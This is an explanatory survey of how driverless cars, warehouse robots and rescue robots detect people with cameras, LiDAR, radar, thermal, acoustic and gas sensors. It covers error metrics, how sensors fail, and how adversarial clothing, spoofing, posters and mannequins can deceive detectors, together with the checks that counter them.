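# How autonomous machines detect people, and how that detection can be deceived, tested and protected

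## The decision a machine makes when it looks for people

Person detection is the task of deciding from sensor data whether a person is present and where. Driverless cars do it to avoid running people over, delivery and warehouse robots do it to stop or steer around them, and drones and rescue robots do it to find them after an accident or a collapse. These machines use several kinds of signals. Cameras record visible light. Thermal cameras image the long-wave infrared radiation that objects emit, at about 8 to 14 micrometres. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to produce a set of 3D points; radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Some radio sensors detect the small body movements of breathing and heartbeat (vital-sign sensing), and some systems search for the phone or tag a person carries.

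Each of these instruments measures light, heat, distance, movement or a radio message, and software infers from this whether a person is present. The inference rests on an assumption, for instance that a warm upright shape on a pavement is a human. Detection goes wrong when the assumption fails, either by accident or because someone made it fail.

### One pedestrian at dusk

Take a woman in a dark coat who steps off a kerb at dusk, forty metres ahead of a car. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, write the path from event to verdict as a chain. They work on radio sensing, but they intend the chain for cameras, LiDAR and radar as well:

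$$X \xrightarrow{\pi} Y \xrightarrow{\varepsilon} M \xrightarrow{\Phi} f \xrightarrow{g} \hat{X}$$

Here $X$ is the physical event, the woman stepping into the road. The arrow $\pi$ is the physical process in which the last daylight and the light from street lamps and headlights reflect off her coat, and a little of that light reaches the lens as the signal $Y$. The arrow $\varepsilon$ is the sensor, which collects the light for a moment, adds some noise and outputs a grid of pixel values, the measurement $M$. Processing $\Phi$ then extracts features $f$, such as edges and outlines or, in a modern detector, the internal values of a neural network. Finally, $g$ turns the features into the inferred event $\hat{X}$. For a camera, that output is a list of detections, each with a box, a label and a confidence score (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026, *SoK*). The machine registers the woman if a box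 around her has the label "person" and a score above a threshold that an engineer chose.

After the machine detects a person, a tracker links the boxes around her from one image to the next, a predictor estimates where she is heading, and a planner decides whether to brake. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same architecture in cars, ground robots and drones. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.

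If the woman's dark coat differs from the dark asphalt behind it by less than the sensor's noise, the information needed to detect her is missing from $M$, and no later step can recover it.

### Two errors and what they cost

A machine can miss a person who is there (a false negative) or detect a phantom person where there is nobody (a false positive). Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but increases phantoms, so whoever sets it needs to know how serious each error would be, which depends heavily on the machine.

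In a car, both missed and phantom detections can hurt people. The survey by Zhang and colleagues traces missed objects through tracking and planning to collisions, and phantom objects to needless braking, which can cause a rear-end crash on a fast road. A warehouse robot that misses a worker can injure him, while a phantom only stops the robot for a few seconds. But if that happens a hundred times in a shift, somebody will start looking for the override. For a rescue robot, a miss is much worse than a phantom because it may leave a living person under the rubble. A phantom wastes a crew's time and exposes them to danger at the wrong spot, but a second reading can often correct it.

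Older figures for "acceptable" performance tend to rest on an unstated assumption that a human driver is also watching the road. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large collection of street images from 31 European cities, considers about 90% correct detection acceptable in driver assistance as long as false alarms are essentially zero. That standard is sensible when an attentive human is driving, but it does not carry over to a driverless car.

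### Counting errors

Researchers score a detector by matching its boxes against boxes that people drew by hand. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* a detection counts as correct when the overlap of the two boxes exceeds half of the area they cover together. With $TP$ for correct detections, $FP$ for phantoms and $FN$ for misses,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

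A detector that reports 95 boxes in images of 100 people, 90 of them correct, has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90. Its miss rate is 0.10. All of these move with the confidence threshold $c$, so average precision condenses the whole range into one number. It takes the eleven recall levels 0, 0.1, …, 1, finds the best precision that the detector reaches at that recall or higher, and averages:

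$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}} \max_{\text{recall}(c)\,\ge\, r} \text{precision}(c)$$

Pedestrian researchers also plot the miss rate against false positives per image. Good detectors in 2018 found around 90% of people at 0.1 to 0.3 false positives per image. On a camera that takes 20 images a second, 0.1 per image means two false positives every second. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* explains why production cars could still use such detectors. Recall rises to 97% for a person 25 metres away, where errors matter most. Software can discard detections that float above the ground or have an impossible height. Tracking removes false positives that do not persist (up to 37% of false positives in one earlier study), and the car does not brake on evidence from a single camera alone.

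An average score can also look good when the detector misses the one object that matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises standard measures for treating many kinds of error alike, however dangerous each one is. *EPSM* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaching a junction fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while the paper's own safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. The scenario is hand-picked and involves a vehicle, but the same arithmetic applies to a missed pedestrian.

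The unit of counting probably matters more than the formula. The unit can be a frame, which is one image or scan, or an encounter, which is one approach to one person, from the moment detection becomes possible until the machine has stopped or passed. Papers on deception report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the deception works, but they define a trial differently. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) calculates its rate across 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) runs 20 separate trials for each combination of distance and angle. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a "sequence-level" success rate, which is the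 share of missed frames in each video, averaged over the videos, rather than a share of encounters.

A detector can miss an object in most frames and the car can still stop for it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks in a simulated car with tracking, planning and brakes. The detector missed one altered stop sign in 71.2% of frames, but the car never ran past the stop line in simulated drives at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The misses came mostly at long range, and the car was tracking the sign before it reached its minimum braking distance.

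People fared worse than stop signs. The YOLOv5 detector missed a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt in 89% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, 37% at 15 to 20 metres and 7% at 5 to 10 metres. The car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, one of ten at 30 mph and six of ten at 35 mph. Ten runs per speed is a small sample, but the increase makes sense because a faster car must start braking farther away, where the detector misses the pedestrian more often.

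The tracker explains part of this. It typically drops an object only after $R$ misses in a row. If misses were independent, each with probability $p$, then $R$ given frames would all be misses with probability $p^R$. For $R = 6$, which Wang and colleagues take from Baidu's Apollo driving software, this is 53% at $p = 0.9$ and 0.3% at $p = 0.37$. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since light and pose barely change from one frame to the next, so long runs of misses are probably more common than this. The simulation also dropped detections at random, so the car may have performed better in it than it would in reality.

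### Three causes that look alike in a log

Suppose a robot's log shows "person, confidence 0.81" at a spot where nobody was standing. Three quite different histories could lie behind that line.

One cause of detection errors is ordinary sensor limits, without anyone trying to deceive the machine. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) manually sorts 402 false detections and 148 missed people from a detector set to allow one false detection every ten images. The detector mistook some tree leaves and traffic lights for people, and missed some people who appeared small or were partly hidden. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) adds reflections, clothes on display and large advertisements to the sources of false detections. Adding a second sensor does not eliminate these errors by itself. *ICAFusion* (2023), a detector that combines visible and thermal images, still mistakes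 some traffic signs and trees for people.

In one experiment in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, a detector trained on daytime images had a miss rate (averaged over a range of false-alarm settings) of 14.5% by day and 33.4% by night. Training on night images reduced the night figure to 18.6%. So a detector may miss the woman in the dark coat at dusk because the developer left low-light images out of the training set, even if the camera is working properly.

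The phantom may instead come from a staged condition, which is a physical scene arranged to make a sensor read it in a particular way, either to test the machine or to deceive it. Or it may come from spoofing, where somebody deliberately gives a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as genuine, such as laser pulses timed to pass for LiDAR echoes. The patterned T-shirt is a staged condition under these definitions, because the camera measures the shirt correctly. Much of the literature uses "spoofing" for both, but the distinction is useful because better signal authentication doesn't protect against staged conditions like the shirt.

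Some cases sit awkwardly:

- **A mannequin in a shop window.** The shopkeeper had no robot in mind, so a detection here is a phantom from an ordinary limit. Carry the same mannequin to the kerb to halt delivery robots and it becomes a staged condition.
- **A person on a poster.** The outline is right and the depth is wrong, which a LiDAR could reveal. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, had annotators mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore, and detections there do not count as mistakes. That is reasonable for ranking detectors. It also means that a detector could register every mannequin in Frankfurt as a pedestrian and lose no points.
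- **A heated dummy on a test track.** There is no person, yet registering one is the right answer. The dummy is a surrogate, a stand-in for a person in a test. The first pedestrian that the car in *Zeus* (2020) met in its student driving competition was a child-sized dummy, and failing to detect it would have counted as a miss.
- **A phone left on a bench.** The radio measurement is accurate and the phone really is there; what fails is the assumption that its owner is too. If the owner forgot it, this is an ordinary limit. If someone left it to draw a search drone, the scene is staged, and if a transmitter imitates a phone that is somewhere else, it is spoofing.

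The log line for the phone could be identical in all those versions. An investigator can tell them apart only with the raw measurements, readings from other sensors, or a record of what was physically at the site.

### Where deception enters and how deep it reaches

An attacker can change the scene with a garment, an object or a projected image, or add light or radio waves to the genuine signal on its way to the sensor. Interference can also disrupt the sensor's processing. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers electromagnetic interference with LiDAR components and sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a weakness in the detector before the machine leaves the factory. The machine can also receive false messages from outside, such as another vehicle's report of a pedestrian who does not exist. Most research concerns the early part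 of the chain. Khan and colleagues find manipulation of the sensor's input in 41 of the 48 studies they review.

An attack can enter at one stage of detection and cause a failure at another. The patterned T-shirt changes the scene, but the light still travels normally and the camera records accurate pixels. The error occurs only when the detector interprets those pixels.

Kortz and colleagues therefore grade a deception by how much of the chain it reproduces. Here $\tilde{X}$ is the false event the attacker wants the machine to infer, $M(\tilde{X})$ is the measurement a real instance of that event would produce, and $M(c)$ is the measurement under the attacker's manipulation $c$.

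- At the **inference level** the verdict is the same: $g(\Phi(M(c))) = g(\Phi(M(\tilde{X})))$.
- At the **feature level** the extracted features are nearly the same: $\Phi(M(c)) \approx \Phi(M(\tilde{X}))$.
- At the **measurement level** the raw data are the same to within the sensor's own noise: $D(M(c), M(\tilde{X})) \le \delta$, where $D$ is a distance and $\delta$ a tolerance set by how well the sensor repeats itself.

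The T-shirt deceives the detector at the inference level. Anyone looking at the picture can see a person in a loud shirt, so the pixels still contain the evidence and a better detector could use it. A deception at the feature level still works if the classifier is replaced, but a check on the raw data may expose it, because the attacker matched only the features and left the rest of the data implausible.

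Software cannot distinguish a fake event from a genuine one if both give the same measurement $M$, because every function of $M$ then gives the same answer for both. A larger network, more training data or a plausibility check on $M$ therefore fails. Kortz and colleagues, who built such deceptions with a programmable radio reflector, point out that they would work against even an ideal inference function. Any remedy must add information that $M$ does not contain, such as data from a second sensor or another viewpoint, or change the measurement itself, for instance by emitting pulses whose timing the attacker cannot predict. A less noisy sensor also helps, because it reduces $\delta$.

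This kind of ambiguity can arise without an attacker. In a single still image, a realistic mannequin sixty metres away may be indistinguishable from a person standing still.

### What an attacker knows, reaches and places

Whether a deception works depends on what the attacker knows and can do, so testers should state their assumptions about both. Attackers are conventionally divided into three groups by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, perhaps the design without the parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe the detector's inputs and outputs, or prepare the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while work on LiDAR and radar mostly assumes white-box knowledge. They also distinguish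 attackers who alter the physical scene from those who act on the sensor directly. Attacking the sensor usually takes more equipment and skill.

Kortz and colleagues describe their attacker unusually well. The attacker can enter the room, inspect the hardware and its positions, place a device there and overhear unencrypted radio traffic, but cannot read or change the sensor's data and does not know how the software reaches its decision. Readers can use this description to work out who might fit it at a real site, such as a visitor, a cleaner or a competitor renting the office next door.

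Other papers assume the attacker has more access than an outsider plausibly could. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point to an attack that computes its false satellite-navigation signals from the target's own LiDAR image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have. They also stress that attacks must persist. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed frame, so an attacker who wants to hide a person has to keep succeeding while the machine, the person or both are moving. The systems attacked in these studies are also usually simpler than real machines. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines several sensors.

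## Choosing which signals to sense

The choice of sensors determines which physical traces of a person a machine relies on. These can include light, heat, movement, phone signals, sound and exhaled carbon dioxide. Each disappears under some ordinary condition, and things other than people can also produce it.

How far a sensor needs to reach depends on the machine. A vehicle at speed $v$ that takes a time $t$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$ stops within

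$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes firmly at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h. A warehouse robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs about one metre. A rescue robot barely moves, so its stopping distance hardly matters, but its sensors have to detect survivors through concrete, brick and dust.

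### A car at night

A colour camera measures reflected light. It shows a pedestrian's outline and clothing in detail but does not measure distance directly, and at night it depends on street lamps and the car's headlamps. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) combines a colour camera with a thermal one, and includes a scene in which only the thermal camera detects a pedestrian beyond the reach of the headlamps.

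A thermal camera works without a lamp, and its range depends mainly on its resolution. With an image 640 pixels wide and a 95° lens, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 78 metres away spans two or three pixels, which is very little to recognise a person by. A 24° lens would give about ten pixels but would miss people at the side of the road. Even with enough pixels, a thermal detection shows only that a warm object with a roughly human outline is present. The contrast fades when the background, such as a wall that has been in the sun all day, is nearly as warm as the pedestrian's skin and clothes.

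LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it. Radar also works in the dark, but it produces a much coarser outline. A pedestrian standing still beside a parked car is hard to pick out with radar because the car returns a far stronger echo and neither is moving.

According to the survey *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), fog and smoke degrade LiDAR the most, because the particles absorb the laser light and scatter it back at the sensor. They also reduce a camera's contrast, but have a negligible effect on millimetre-wave radar because its wavelength is far larger than the particles. If an engineer added LiDAR to a camera to cope with the dark, a foggy night would therefore degrade both sensors.

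The robotaxi company Waymo uses most of these signals in its current vehicles. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs, 6 radars and a set of external microphones, and covers the surroundings up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). When the system began fully autonomous operation, Waymo (2026) explained that the cameras read signs and traffic lights, the LiDAR supplies precise distances near pedestrians and opening car doors, and the radar tracks objects in rain and snow. The microphones pick up sirens and railway crossings, so they contribute little to finding pedestrians. Waymo lists no thermal camera.

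The manufacturer makes these claims without giving any detection scores for people. The sensors' 500-metre range is probably well beyond the distance at which the software can recognise a pedestrian. The combination works well in darkness because LiDAR and radar both emit their own signals. It works less well in thick fog, where the radar still works but is the sensor least able to tell a person from a post. A thermal camera would help here. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* cites a project called AWARE, which compared wavebands in poor visibility and found long-wave infrared the best for detecting pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

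### A robot among shelves

In a warehouse, distances are short and lighting is usually adequate. The main difficulty is that shelves hide people until they are close to the machine.

Tamim, Matic-Flierl and Roscher (2026), in *A Comparative Study of 3D Person Detection*, compared how well people can be detected with cameras, LiDAR and a combination of the two. They trained one detector for each option (BEVDepth, PointPillars and DAL, respectively) using JRDB, a dataset of 64 minutes of recordings from a mobile robot that drove around a university campus, indoors and outdoors. Each detector had to place a three-dimensional box around every person, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 0.3. Average precision on the test recordings was 24.8% for cameras, 58.1% for LiDAR and 73.2% for the combination.

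On a separate validation set they broke the scores down by distance. Within 3 metres the cameras scored 58.5%, LiDAR 72.1% and the combination 87.7%. Between 7 and 25 metres the scores were 15.3%, 47.2% and 67.0%. So the combination lost about 24% of its score with distance and LiDAR about 35%. (The paper's text attaches these two percentages to the wrong detectors and concludes that LiDAR alone holds up especially well.)

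Occlusion lowered the scores more. For people in full view, the cameras scored 49.0%, LiDAR 69.0% and the combination 84.1%. For heavily occluded people, the scores were 6.2%, 21.6% and 39.0%. A worker who steps out from behind a rack is heavily occluded at first, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for a warehouse. No choice among these sensors solves the problem, but a robot can slow down before the end of an aisle or use a sensor mounted on the building that covers the blind corner.

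JRDB's scoring favours LiDAR in two ways. It leaves out anybody with ten or fewer LiDAR points on them, so failing to detect a person the laser barely reaches does not count as a miss. It also gives no credit to a camera detector that finds a person in the image but gets the distance wrong. The cameras' 6.2% therefore reflects errors in locating people in three dimensions more than failures to detect them. A camera could work better than this figure suggests on a slow robot that only needs to know that somebody is ahead.

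Tamim and colleagues also corrupted the sensor data. The combined detector scored 64.3% on the uncorrupted data. Random errors of about 10 centimetres in the LiDAR points reduced its score to 12.8%, below the LiDAR-only detector's 29.4% under the same noise. LiDAR data that lagged ten frames behind the cameras reduced its score to 20.8%. Under the heaviest camera noise, the combined detector still scored 64.2%, but the camera-only detector fell from 30.1% to 1.8%.

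Tamim and colleagues trace this result to DAL's design, which keeps image features out of the calculation that positions the box. The cameras can help DAL classify a cluster of points as a person, but they cannot locate that person if the LiDAR fails, so a robot using DAL still depends on LiDAR even though it carries both sensors.

The cameras did help against crosstalk, in which one LiDAR picks up pulses from another. At the highest level of simulated crosstalk, the LiDAR-only detector's score fell from 51.5% to 8.1%, while the combination still scored 60.9%. That matters in a warehouse where many robots carry LiDAR. The fog simulation is less informative because it put a grey layer over the camera images but left the LiDAR data unchanged. DAL's score of 64.0% in that test is therefore not evidence of how it would perform in real fog or smoke.

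JRDB scores combine misses and phantoms, so an older study is a better guide to which objects cause phantoms. *Robust Sensor Fusion for Finding HRI Partners in a Crowd* (Pourmehr, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes an outdoor robot that looks for a person who wants its attention. Its laser scanner detects legs up to 10 metres away, but furniture, trees, bushes and trash cans produce similar readings. Table legs and shelf uprights would presumably do the same in a warehouse. Its camera detects torsos up to 8 metres away but does poorly when the person is partly covered, or is much taller or shorter than the software allows for. Its microphones detect the direction of a sound but not its distance. Passing buses, construction work and other people's conversations set them off, and loud noise causes misses by drowning out a voice.

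Pourmehr and colleagues therefore required two of the three signals to agree. In one experiment, the robot picked the right person out of a group of eight in 21 of 24 trials. It failed when construction noise happened to come from the direction of a silent bystander whose legs and torso were in view, so the sensors agreed on the wrong person even though they were all working.

Ultrasonic sensors are a cheap addition for detecting objects at very short range. The sensor emits a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo, which takes about 17 milliseconds to return from an object 3 metres away. A wide beam can cover the space just in front of a robot, and it also detects glass, which laser light mostly passes through. Soft clothing absorbs some of the sound and slanted surfaces reflect it away, so the useful range is a few metres at best. An echo is enough reason for a robot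 to stop, but it doesn't show whether the object is a worker or a carton.

Thermal cameras and radar are an alternative where dust or poor lighting makes ordinary cameras unreliable. Cai, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Human Detection under Visual Degradation via Thermal and mmWave Radar Fusion*, recorded 24,241 frames of twelve volunteers in offices, corridors, atriums and kitchens. They found that thermal images lose detail when everything in view has a similar temperature, and that a hot lamp in the background reduces the contrast of everything else. In narrow corridors, radar reflections off the walls added extra points that made the person hard to distinguish. Aisles between metal racks are likely to cause the same problem.

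Their detector weights thermal and radar features by their estimated uncertainty. Averaged over ten increasingly strict overlap thresholds, its precision was 0.644, against 0.527 for a thermal detector and 0.194 for a radar detector. But at the loosest threshold, an overlap of one half, the combined detector scored 0.962 and the thermal detector 0.951. Adding radar made the bounding boxes fit better but hardly improved the detection of people. A machine that only needs to detect whether someone is present would gain little from radar in these rooms.

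Even those figures are probably optimistic. Cai and colleagues divided the frames at random, so almost identical neighbouring frames are likely to be in both the training and test data. They also generated the reference boxes by running a detector on ordinary colour images, so the score cannot cover scenes too dark or smoky for a colour camera, which are the main reason to build such a system.

*mmTherm* (Chang, Jouaber and Zhang, 2026) tested how well radar combined with a very coarse thermal sensor (32 by 24 pixels) locates people absent from the training data. An existing network that merges the two sensors' features was accurate for familiar people, but for new people its distance error was 124 millimetres, compared with 61 millimetres for a method that used only radar. The network had learned to combine the features in a way that wasted the radar's best measurement, distance. Chang and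 colleagues' method instead uses the thermal image to find the directions of body joints and the radar to find their distances, then applies a final correction. This cut the overall position error by 38% compared with the best earlier method. The experiments measured position and posture, so they leave open whether the system would also miss fewer people.

### A rescue robot in rubble

In *Human Detection for Robotic Urban Search and Rescue*, Burion (2004) lists the properties of a victim that a robot could measure: voice, temperature, clothing texture, motion, scent, skin colour and shape. He considered cameras, heat sensors, microphones, laser and ultrasonic rangefinders, radar and carbon dioxide sensors, then chose a camera, a thermal camera and a pyroelectric sensor, which responds to changes in infrared radiation. He required low cost and weight, which still shape many designs.

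One example is the survivor detector in *l-Detect* (Poola, John and colleagues, 2024), which is built around a thermopile array, a simple heat sensor with 8 by 8 pixels. It weighs under 20 grams, costs about 30 dollars and fits on a toy car. The paper's main result is an accuracy of 100% to 88% at distances from 0.5 to 4.5 metres. At 4.5 metres and an air temperature of 25 °C, the device detected a standing person in 100% of cases and a sitting one in 90%, but it detected people in only 72% to 73% of cases when just the head, the torso or the limbs showed, which is closer to the situation of survivors under debris.

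Geometry accounts for much of the decline. The array covers 60° with eight pixels across, so each pixel covers 7.5°. At 1.5 metres, a pixel covers a patch about 20 centimetres wide, roughly the size of a head. At 4.5 metres, the patch is about 59 centimetres wide, and a head fills perhaps a seventh of it. If the head is 7 °C warmer than the background, the pixel's reading rises by only about 1 °C.

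Poola and colleagues tested the device in real debris only at distances of up to 2.25 metres, with an exposed arm or leg. Sun-warmed patches, heaters, lamps and hot metal rods caused false alarms. They retrained the software on such cases but give no false-alarm rate. When the surroundings reach about 32 °C, skin and background are the same temperature and one of the two main algorithms stops working. It also sets its threshold from the first 15 frames, assuming that nobody is in view, which is risky if the robot starts next to a victim.

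Smoke is much less of a problem for heat sensors. Kulhandjian, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *AI-based Human Detection and Localization in Heavy Smoke*, filled a garage with artificial smoke until a person inside was invisible to the naked eye. They trained one network on thermal camera images and another on radar signals, and each reached about 98% accuracy. The task was easy because the networks only had to choose between a person at 1, 5 or 10 metres and no person, and the validation images came from the same collection as the training images. The thermal camera worked best on people who kept still and the radar on people who moved, so using both could help, but they report no score for the two combined.

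Colour and thermal cameras cannot detect people through debris, so *PDSR* (2024), a search system for drones, uses radar to find people under the surface. How deep the waves reach depends on the material, the signal and the drone's height. One of its radars outputs 1 for "human presence" when the frequency shift caused by movement exceeds a threshold. Because this radar detects only movement, a curtain in the wind, a rat or water dripping from a pipe might also trigger it.

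Breathing and heartbeat are more specific because they repeat at a fairly steady rate, though the chest moves far less with each heartbeat than with each breath. *Victim Detection and Localization in Emergencies* (2022) reports that radar can detect them from up to several metres away. Other movement nearby, including the equipment operators' own, can mask the signal.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots that measure the breathing of casualties already in view. One method uses radar, and another uses a thermal camera to track the temperature around the nostrils. The thermal method's readings agreed with a chest sensor about 90% of the time when the face and breath differed from the surrounding air by at least 5 °F (about 3 °C). On a hot day, the thermal method would fail along with an ordinary thermal detector,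 so one should not count as independent confirmation of the other.

Microphones can pick up cries, tapping and movement without a line of sight. *Detecting the Unseen* (2023) points out that these sounds are hard for anyone but an experienced operator to recognise at a noisy earthquake site. Microphones may also miss the people who most need help, because an unconscious victim may make no sound.

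Exhaled carbon dioxide reaches the sensor through gaps rather than through the material. Suppose somebody breathes out the gas at a rate $G$ in a void of volume $V$, and fresh air flows through at a rate $Q$. If the air mixes well, the excess concentration after a time $t$ is

$$c(t) = \frac{G}{Q}\left(1 - e^{-Qt/V}\right).$$

A resting adult exhales roughly 0.2 litres of carbon dioxide a minute. In a sealed void of 2 cubic metres, this raises the concentration by 100 parts per million every minute, doubling the outdoor level within five minutes. If a draught brings in one cubic metre of outside air a minute, the excess never rises above 200 parts per million. *An Analysis on the Performance of a Mobile Platform with Gas Sensors* (2021) makes this calculation in more detail, accounting for the size of the openings, the wind and the temperature difference between the void and the outside.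 The analysis is theoretical, so it can indicate when carbon dioxide sensing should work but doesn't measure how often it does.

One trial supports a limited role for carbon dioxide sensing. *Evaluation of a Sensor System for Detecting Humans Trapped under Rubble* (2018) tested a carbon dioxide sensor, a thermal camera and a microphone in a simulated disaster area. The carbon dioxide sensor narrowed the search area, and the thermal camera confirmed the victim's position.

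The remaining signal comes from phones and smartwatches. *Victim Detection and Localization in Emergencies* proposes to find victims by the radio signals these devices emit. This works even if the victim is silent and motionless, provided the device has power and the debris lets its signal through. However, the signal establishes only that a transmitter is present. The device may be away from its owner, like the phone left on a bench, or the owner may be dead.

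### The signals side by side

The ranges below come from particular sensors under particular conditions, so they indicate scale rather than limits.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What a detection establishes | Useful range | What defeats it without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | Reflected light | A human outline in an image | 8 m for torsos on a small robot; farther on a car, but headlamps limit it at night | Darkness, glare, fog, occlusion, debris |
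| LiDAR | Return time of laser pulses | A surface of a certain shape and position | 10 m for legs; tests on JRDB reach 25 m | Fog, smoke, occlusion; furniture and bushes resemble legs |
| Radar | Return time and frequency shift of radio waves | A reflecting object and its speed | 10 m in the smoke test; farther on a car | Reflections in corridors, people standing still near large objects |
| Heat | Emitted infrared radiation | A warm object | 4.5 m with 64 pixels; beyond the headlamps with a car's thermal camera | Surroundings near skin temperature, heaters, sunlight, debris |
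| Ultrasound | Return time of a sound pulse | An object at some distance | A few metres | Soft clothing, slanted surfaces |
| Breathing and heartbeat | Small repeated movements | A moving chest, or something that moves like one | Some metres | Other movement nearby, metal in the debris |
| Sound | Air pressure | A source of sound in some direction | About 10 m on a small robot | Noise, echoes, a silent victim |
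| Carbon dioxide | Gas concentration | A source of the gas nearby | The void and the air that leaves it | Draughts, engines, fire |
| Carried devices | Radio transmissions | A transmitter | Varies with the radio and the debris | Flat battery, device switched off or away from its owner |

### Choosing signals that fail for different reasons

A second sensor is most useful when it works in conditions where the first fails. Engineers should therefore choose signals by what causes each one to fail, as well as by how well each performs alone.

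Suppose a rescue robot starts with a thermal camera, whose main weaknesses are debris in the line of sight and surroundings near skin temperature. A colour camera would be cheap to add and would help an operator recognise a hand or a sleeve, but a slab that blocks the thermal camera's view of a victim would also block the colour camera's. A second thermal sensor would be an even worse choice, because both thermal sensors would also fail on a hot afternoon.

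Radar that detects breathing is a better second choice because it works through many kinds of debris and the rubble's temperature doesn't affect it. It is less reliable when other things move or when metal blocks the radio waves. Metal is common in collapsed buildings because reinforced concrete contains steel. It can also block a phone's signal, so a phone receiver can fail in the same places as the radar it is meant to back up.

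A carbon dioxide sensor covers that gap as long as air can leave the void. Steel does not stop the gas, and movement and warm weather do not hide it. A draught can hide it but does not affect the radar. A microphone adds little weight and can find a conscious victim beyond the reach of the other sensors, but the robot should never treat silence as evidence that nobody is there.

The robot can first measure carbon dioxide to choose an area, then listen there and search for breathing with radar, and finally bring the thermal camera close to any opening to confirm the victim's position. If the radar detects breathing but the thermal camera finds nothing, the victim may be behind a slab, so the robot should not cancel the alert.

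Even with this selection, a few rescuers standing near the robot can set off all of its sensors at once, because they are warm, they move, breathe and talk, and they carry phones. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding another sensor of the same sort would not fix it. The robot should take its readings before the crew climbs onto the pile, or while they stand well back and keep quiet.

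## Checking cameras and LiDAR

Cars and warehouse robots find people mostly with cameras and LiDAR, and the software behind both relies on assumptions that the raw measurements cannot confirm. A camera records the light arriving from each direction, and its detector relies on the assumption that a person-shaped pattern of light comes from a person. LiDAR records when a pulse of light arrives, and its electronics rely on the assumption that the pulse came from the sensor's own laser and travelled straight to a surface and back.

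### Pictures, projections and mannequins

A camera flattens the scene and loses distance in the process. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ covers

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. A 60-centimetre picture of a pedestrian at 20 metres therefore covers as many pixels as a 1.8-metre pedestrian at 60 metres. If the print is good, the pixel values are nearly the same too.

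Training does little to teach a detector to distinguish people from posters of people. Developers train it on street images in which annotators drew boxes around people, and it learns whichever combination of head, shoulders and legs separates those boxes from the background. A poster of a person has the same combination. Posters are also rare in ordinary street images, so mistaking them for people barely raises the detector's training loss, and the CityPersons scoring rules don't penalize the mistake.

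Projected images exploit the same weakness. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a vehicle's camera system mistook projected traffic signs for real ones. Signs are easier to imitate this way than pedestrians because real signs are also flat. A projector can only add light, so its image is faint in daylight and on dark asphalt. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists five attacks that use light, against face recognition, image classifiers and sign detectors. This survey therefore provides much less evidence on projected people than on clothing.

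The cheapest check uses perspective and needs no extra hardware. On a flat road, the software can work out a figure's distance from the point where it touches the ground, then use that distance and the figure's height in pixels to calculate its real height. If the small picture stands on the road, the software calculates that the pedestrian is 60 centimetres tall and 20 metres away, and can discard it. But a strict minimum height also endangers small children and people who have fallen, and a life-size picture on the pavement still passes.

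A machine can tell a life-size picture from a real person by measuring depth, but it needs a LiDAR or some other way to measure distance. If a LiDAR takes a measurement every 0.2°, its columns of points are 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so about seven columns fall on a person half a metre wide. Across those columns, a real body curves by perhaps 20 centimetres, while the points on a poster lie in one plane. At 60 metres the columns are 21 centimetres apart and only two or three hit the person, which is too few to show the curve. The software can still check whether the figure stands clear of the wall behind it, which would catch a poster on the wall but not a free-standing cardboard cut-out.

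A person leaning against a wall or lying on the road also looks nearly flat, so it's safer for a depth check to lower the confidence of a detection than to delete the detection.

A mannequin passes both checks because its height and depth are right. It never moves, but someone waiting to cross may also stay still for several seconds. A rule that discarded motionless figures would prevent some false detections but miss some people, which is a worse error for a car. Detecting heat and breathing can help distinguish people from mannequins, though both methods have weaknesses that later sections cover. A car with only a camera and LiDAR should probably slow down for mannequins.

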